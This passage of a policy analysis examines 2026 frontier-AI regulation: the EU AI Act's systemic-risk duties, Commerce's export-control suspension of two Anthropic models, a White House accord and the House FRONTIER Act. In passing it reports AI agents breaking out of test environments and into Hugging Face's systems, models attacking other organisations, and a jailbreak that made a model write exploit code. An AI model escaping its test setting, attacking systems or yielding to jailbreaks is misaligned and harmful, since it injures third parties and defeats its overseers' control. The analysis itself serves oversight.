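It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The preamble defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older models fall out of that definition as the best ones improve, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But the preamble also lists better algorithms as grounds for adjustment, and these are a reason to lower it. The Commission has to choose whether the threshold should track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger.

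The Commission's power to designate individual models is more useful here. It can place a model in the systemic-risk class regardless of its training compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users. The law presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

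The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the law firm Pinsent Masons discussed as a complication for the compute threshold, shows why this power matters. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet V3 competed with some of the best models of its day. The threshold would have covered V3 only if it had already been lowered.

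Designation works only if officials notice the model. The law requires a developer to notify whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, even if training used fewer than 10^25 operations. But Article 51 contains no benchmark for identifying those capabilities, although the Commission may add one, so developers below the threshold are largely left to judge their own models. This flexibility answers the objection to a fixed threshold on paper, but in practice the EU has so far applied a fixed threshold with an exception that the Commission does not appear to have used.

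### The duties and the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the class, its developer must also evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces these four duties. The duty to mitigate goes beyond anything in the American state laws, because the Commission can tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate.

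The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published on July 10, 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It includes commitments to adopt a safety framework and to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies.

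Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code. Meta's refusal matters more for catastrophic risk than xAI's partial signature, because xAI accepted the chapter that covers that risk.

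The Code is stricter than the Act on outside testing. The Act's preamble accepts "internal or independent external testing", so a developer could do all the testing itself. The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already been through the full assessment. The second is for a developer that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not find anyone qualified. That developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

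Unlike the Illinois auditor, these evaluators test the model itself, so they can discover that it is dangerous even if the company has followed every procedure. But they don't check the company's conduct. The Code leaves that check largely to the developer itself, which must divide responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance among its people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives a detailed checklist for this measure because it was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification.

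### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as still the Office's first choice. If the talks fail, the Office can demand documents, test a model itself, or require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

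The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The Act has no revenue floor, so smaller developers that are exempt from fines in the three American states could face the full €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must prove intent or negligence and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

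The "digital omnibus", a law that simplified the AI Act in July 2026, changed little for these models. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not amend Articles 51 to 55 or the article on fines. It gave the AI Office new powers to enter company premises and copy records, but only when the Office investigates AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. For the models themselves, the Office's main tools are requests for information and access to the model. An official who doubted a reported compute figure would therefore have to rely mostly on documents the developer supplied. Even if the new right of entry applied to models, it would be of limited help, because it covers only premises in the EU and the largest American developers do most of their training elsewhere.

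The AI Office took its first formal action within weeks, sending requests for information to model developers in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the Office. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations.

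The Commission did not at first name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during test runs. In the best-known case, in July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If so, the duty to report serious incidents did not give officials the early warning it was meant to, though this does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

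By early December the Commission had announced no fine or withdrawal under these rules, and a request for information is not a finding of breach. The Commission also does not appear to have said how many models developers have notified. Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Without that list, outsiders cannot check whether a large model is missing from it.

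Staffing may be the tightest limit on enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can draw on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The omnibus promised the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

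The Office can also learn of breaches from informants. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel open to engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer, a wider group than the employees California protects. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer, but members of the public cannot use the general complaints tool for breaches of the model rules.

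### Too heavy or too weak

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company refused to sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Trump administration objects to the EU's digital rules more broadly. Neither complaint included a cost figure, and there seems to be no public estimate of what the systemic-risk duties cost. Notifying regulators should cost almost nothing, because developers have to plan their compute anyway. Evaluations, outside testers and security cost much more, though the leading developers already do much of this work.

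On the chips assumed earlier, a training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A well-funded startup can afford that, but a full programme of risk assessment and outside evaluation could add a lot to the cost. The complaint that these requirements are burdensome is therefore weak from Meta but stronger from a company a hundredth of its size.

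Critics on the other side think the outside checks are too easy to avoid. A developer can skip them if it judges its new model to be as safe as an old one, or if its own search finds no qualified evaluator. The first exception makes sense for a minor update, where repeating every test would waste scarce expertise. The second is harder to defend, since a company that doesn't want outside evaluators has little reason to search well. The AI Office can question either decision, and its August requests suggest that it has started to do so.

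That makes the Office's willingness to act crucial. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that regulators should focus on the few developers of the most capable models. The Office has little choice but to do so, because it has only 36 evaluators. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects it to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

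## Federal action in 2026 without a new statute

No American statute lets officials withdraw a model the way the European Commission can. In June 2026, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export control law to force two models offline for 18 days. President Trump could cite that episode when he said in September that existing authorities over AI were adequate. The administration's other main measures, an executive order on early access to models and an accord with AI company leaders, depend on the companies' consent.

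### Early access under the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Fortune (2026), the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

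The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would help officials choose those partners. The agencies do not appear to have announced a finished framework.

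The 30 days run from when the government gets access to the model to when partners do, so officials could have it for longer before its public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered two days would still be taking part. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that an earlier version of the order had allowed 90. The order also covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking, although the state laws treat both as catastrophic risks.

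Section 3(c) states that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. However, a later paragraph preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce used one of those laws ten days later.

### CAISI's testing agreements and capacity

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, was already testing models by agreement. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI signs agreements regarding frontier AI national security testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities.

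These agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn much more from these versions, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

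CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $10 million, unchanged from the two previous years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a secondary source. No reliable public figure exists for the size of its staff. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing, so CAISI is probably no larger than the EU's 36-person evaluation unit. BIS, the Commerce bureau that proposed the 2024 reporting rule, has about 12 times as much money just for enforcing export controls. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) calls CAISI underfunded and says it lacks a confirmed director.

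Developers can make up some of the shortfall. In June, Anthropic promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators and a significant amount of computing power for their tests. Such support helps a small agency but also makes it depend on the companies it examines.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

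At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the order. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

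The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds Commerce cited in this letter. One was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

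The letter was a response to a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

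Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable posed no unique danger. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

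According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not prove Commerce wrong, because strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But if much weaker models could do the same thing, suspending Fable did little to limit what attackers could do. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary.

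On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new automated filter, called a classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. His letter did not define what would count as a breach and, as Spencer Fane points out, guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal.

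### What review the company could get

A company facing a federal order can usually ask a court to decide whether the agency acted arbitrarily, but Congress largely removed that option for export controls. The 2018 act exempts them from the sections of federal administrative law that require public notice and comment on new rules and provide for ordinary court review (see Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024)). A challenger can still argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

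The government did little internal review either. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. In a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two members from each party asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the act's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the order.

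Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Legion had a reasonable case. When someone uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only the model's answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians.

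Commerce could also argue that access to a model may transfer some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could use that access to distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters did not work.

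Even if the order was lawful, export control is an unreliable way to halt a model. The June order stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving every American, including criminals. Export controls also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can contain the weights once a developer has published them. And export controls would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model or using it internally with American staff.

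### The September accord

By September the administration had become more open to outside checks. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, called the accord a change of posture because officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do the audits and Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

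The accord is one page long and calls for four layers of control in each company:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
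- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them

It is broader than the June order, which covers only cyber capabilities and access before release. The controls should also ensure that models do not break into other systems. This requirement responds to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months.

The accord's external audit is similar to the compliance audit in Illinois's act, but the accord lacks the act's detailed rules on independence, timing and publication. It also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board.

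A company that never hired an auditor would face no penalty under the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, with a committee of about ten people watching over the whole effort. The accord would give neither the overseer nor the committee power to fine a company or demand its records. State law could apply indirectly, because California's Attorney General could seek a fine if a company wrote the accord's audit into its published safety framework and then failed to carry it out.

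Public embarrassment might be enough to hold firms to the accord if they already use outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to doing so before they signed, so the accord requires little more of them. It matters most for signatories that would rather not be audited, but embarrassment is least likely to work on them. According to the accord itself, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

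### The case for voluntary access

The administration argues that government should work with AI companies rather than burden them with mandates. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this with what it calls President Biden's "top-down" approach. The administration did act quickly. Trump issued the June order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, while Illinois's audit duty will take effect almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. Officials can also revise a classified benchmark whenever models improve, without asking Congress to change a threshold.

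Cooperation may also give testers more than a legal duty would. A company that wants CAISI's help can lend engineers and supply a version of its model without safeguards, whereas a company forced to cooperate might hand over only what the law required. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports CAISI's claim that its agreements give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and lead companies to improve their products.

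In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, though no statute required it to. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment". OpenAI agreed two weeks after Anthropic had lost two models overnight, so it is hard to know how freely it did so. Kessler later made the connection himself, telling Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June order.

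### Withdrawal, standards and due process

A threat of this kind makes cooperation more likely but doesn't make it mandatory. A developer can still end its agreement with CAISI, offer a shorter testing period or withhold its most capable model. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, and Kessler answered only that BIS could restrict the model's distribution. That power is of little use if officials don't know what the model can do. A later president could also revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, whereas bills for mandatory testing would bind both companies and presidents.

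Fable's history also suggests that voluntary testing does not tell a company whether it may safely release a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company worked with the American and British governments and outside groups in the weeks before the launch to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Commerce suspended the model three days after its release. Anthropic had warned that some jailbreaks would succeed, but nobody had agreed how serious one had to be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

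Without such a standard, observers could not rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June suspension. One critic had told Fortune when Trump signed the June order that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" reviews against companies it was clashing with. None of this shows that Commerce acted out of spite, but a published standard and a written finding would have made the accusation easier to test.

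According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed procedure, and Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

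The government can suspend a model quickly and still disclose the standard it applied and set an end date for the order. Speed is its best argument for improvised orders, because a real emergency would leave no time for a hearing before a suspension. The Atlantic Council proposes that the executive branch make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model, send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. The Fable suspension lasted 18 days, so it would have fit within that limit. Congress could write similar limits into a statutory emergency power.

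The Atlantic Council would also have CAISI make the technical finding and let BIS act only on that finding. This would put the decision closer to the people who test models, but it could damage the voluntary system, because a developer that knew its test results might lead to a shutdown would have good reason to show CAISI less. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer, which would require another way to find out what their models can do.

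## The FRONTIER Act: coverage, reporting, emergency orders and state law

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill, would explicitly allow the Commerce Secretary to order a halt to a frontier model. These orders would require written reasons, have time limits and be subject to court review, all of which were missing when Commerce suspended Fable. The bill would also turn most of the duties in the three state laws into federal ones with larger fines. As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from enforcing their own versions, but one of its two lead sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

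### From the June draft to the November revision

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released on June 4, 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos moved her to join.

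The draft's safety rules would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold the state laws use for large developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed outside auditors every six months. States would have lost the power to regulate how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. Both the limits on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

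The freeze drew most of the criticism. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters. It lists the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the groups that challenged the draft's treatment of state law. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

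As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors divided it up instead, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. It replaced the draft's revenue threshold with tests based on both revenue and AI spending, and dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. It would override fewer state laws than the draft, but permanently. Public Knowledge now supported the bill, according to a statement from Trahan that Capitol Releases archived.

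On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a further revision but not its full text, so the July text is still the only complete version. The revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that it would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face new disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

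### Who the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Those in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, summaries of risk from internal use, registration |
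| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed outside body |

The copy of the bill on Lori Trahan's website prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. This is plainly a typesetting error, and her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure.

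The dollar amounts are totals for the previous 36 months, including affiliates, and a company must recalculate them on the first of every month. A developer therefore enters the large tier when it averages about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending. For the very large tier, the averages are $1.67 billion and $3.33 billion.

This change covers some companies that the June draft would have missed. A startup that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million on AI would be a large developer under the bill, though its revenue is far below the old threshold. The change also excludes some companies. A retailer with $10 billion in annual sales that trained one frontier model and spent $500 million on AI over three years would be a large developer under California law but not under the bill.

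Spending is a better guide than sales to what a young AI company can build, but the bill requires a developer to meet the revenue test as well. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing for three years while working on a single powerful model would stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent, and would not need a safety framework, an audit or registration. Even a company with ordinary sales could pay for several training runs of 10^26 operations before its revenue reached $1 billion, since each run costs about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

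The bill does not cover a company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if the company has spent $10 billion. It also does not let officials designate such a company's models individually, a power the European Commission has.

### Thresholds that can only go up

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system. This official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Raising the dollar thresholds makes sense, since inflation would otherwise pull in smaller and smaller companies. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the bill does not allow.

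If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold that was right when the bill became law would be nine times too high two years later. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. If the review found that dangerous models fell below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

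The restriction assures small developers that an official cannot bring them under the act without a vote in Congress. That assurance is reasonable, because agencies tend to expand their own authority. The sponsors could have kept much of it by letting officials lower only the compute threshold, since the revenue and spending tests would still keep small companies out of the tiers with heavier requirements.

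### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of entering the tier if that is later. The framework would have to cover much the same topics as the state laws require.

The important addition is that the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The states let companies write their own rules, and federal regulations could end that if they were detailed enough. The drafting leaves some doubt about enforcement, because the minimum requirements come from section 3, while the fines are for violations of section 4, which sets out what a framework must contain but does not mention the regulations. Trahan's office says in its summary that frameworks must conform to the regulations, and one added sentence in section 4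 would make that clear.

Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to include the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment the developer made under its framework. Developers in the lowest tier need not have a framework, so this requirement may add very little to their reports.

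Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but they would have to send the Under Secretary the complete version, which the state laws only require them to keep on file. A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication if it gave the Under Secretary the report in the meantime. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to selected partners might have qualified for this delay.

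The Act's ban on false statements is narrower than the state bans. It covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate. A misleading claim about catastrophic risk in a blog post or in the safety framework would not break this rule.

### Incident reports

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody were harmed. As in New York and Illinois, developers would have 72 hours to report most incidents and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public could also report incidents.

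As under the state laws, large developers would also send officials summaries, normally quarterly, of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 shows how much depends on the definitions. Shortly before the sponsors introduced the bill, an agent running on two of the company's models broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test. In the sponsors' announcement, which Lori Trahan's office issued, Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin referred to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

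Even if at least one of the two models was a frontier model, OpenAI would have had no catastrophic harm to report, because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would have had a theft to report only if someone had obtained OpenAI's own weights, because the duty covers incidents involving the developer's own frontier models. It might have had to report deception, but only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had thereby shown a materially greater catastrophic risk, and an agent can break out of a test without deceiving anyone.

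That leaves loss of control, which the bill does not define. An agent that reaches another company's systems against its developer's wishes seems a clear case. OpenAI could reply that it never lost control of the model because it could have stopped the agent at any time. The first reading is better, since an attack that has already succeeded is hard to describe as controlled. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that its agent was responsible. California's law would not have required a report of the loss of control, because it covers such a loss only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

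Houchin said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but the bill would allow much of the information about it to stay confidential. Incident reports would go to the Under Secretary in confidence, and to any state attorney general who has opted in to receive them. Congress would get anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2028. Expanding incident reporting, as Trahan proposes, could settle what counts as loss of control, but it would not by itself make the reports public.

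### Registration and the office behind it

As in New York and Illinois, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement about itself and its owners and paying a fee. A privately held company would have to list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

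A company that failed to register would face a fine of $10,000 a day, ten times the rate in New York and Illinois. But the register would list only companies, with no information about their models. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have required notice of large training runs up to six months ahead, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent requirement. Officials might learn about a model from the quarterly summaries before its release, but only once the developer had begun to use it internally.

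Within 180 days, the Under Secretary's office would have to write three sets of regulations, on frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors, and the types of modification that trigger new duties. It would also have to set up confidential channels for reports. The bill provides no money for this, apart from fees that cover the cost of the register. The June draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its current annual budget.

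*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all its duties to the new Under Secretary. The writer does not expect CAISI to function well after recent departures, but doubts that a new office in the same department would do better. Reports are of little use unless someone with technical knowledge reads them, so the lack of funding seems a more serious weakness than the choice of office.

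### What the fines amount to

The maximum fine for breaking the framework, transparency or incident rules is $1 million per violation. Each day a violation continues counts as another violation, so the maximum for one that lasts a year is $365 million.

| Average annual revenue | $365 million as a share of it |
|---|---|
| $16.7 million (minimum for the large tier) | About 2,200% |
| $1.67 billion (minimum for the very large tier) | 22% |
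| $50 billion | 0.7% |

For a company that barely qualifies for the large tier, the maximum fine would exceed the $333 million a year it must spend on AI to qualify. A court could impose less, although the bill lists no factors for it to weigh. A company with $50 billion in revenue could absorb the same fine. The European Union's limit of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for that company, more than the bill's maximum for four violations that each lasted all year.

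Daily fines work best when a company is plainly failing to perform a duty, such as publishing a framework, because the fines add up until the company complies. It is less clear how they apply to a single false statement in a report. A court might count one violation on the day of publication, or a new one every day until the company corrected the report.

The penalties cover every frontier developer, whereas the state laws fine only large ones. The federal Attorney General could sue for a fine or for an injunction, a court order to comply. The injunction may be the stronger threat to the richest companies, since ignoring one is contempt of court. State attorneys general who had opted in could bring the same cases, although the federal Attorney General could take over by suing the company for the same violations. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, defended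 the June draft's version of this arrangement as a way to keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure."

### How an emergency order would work

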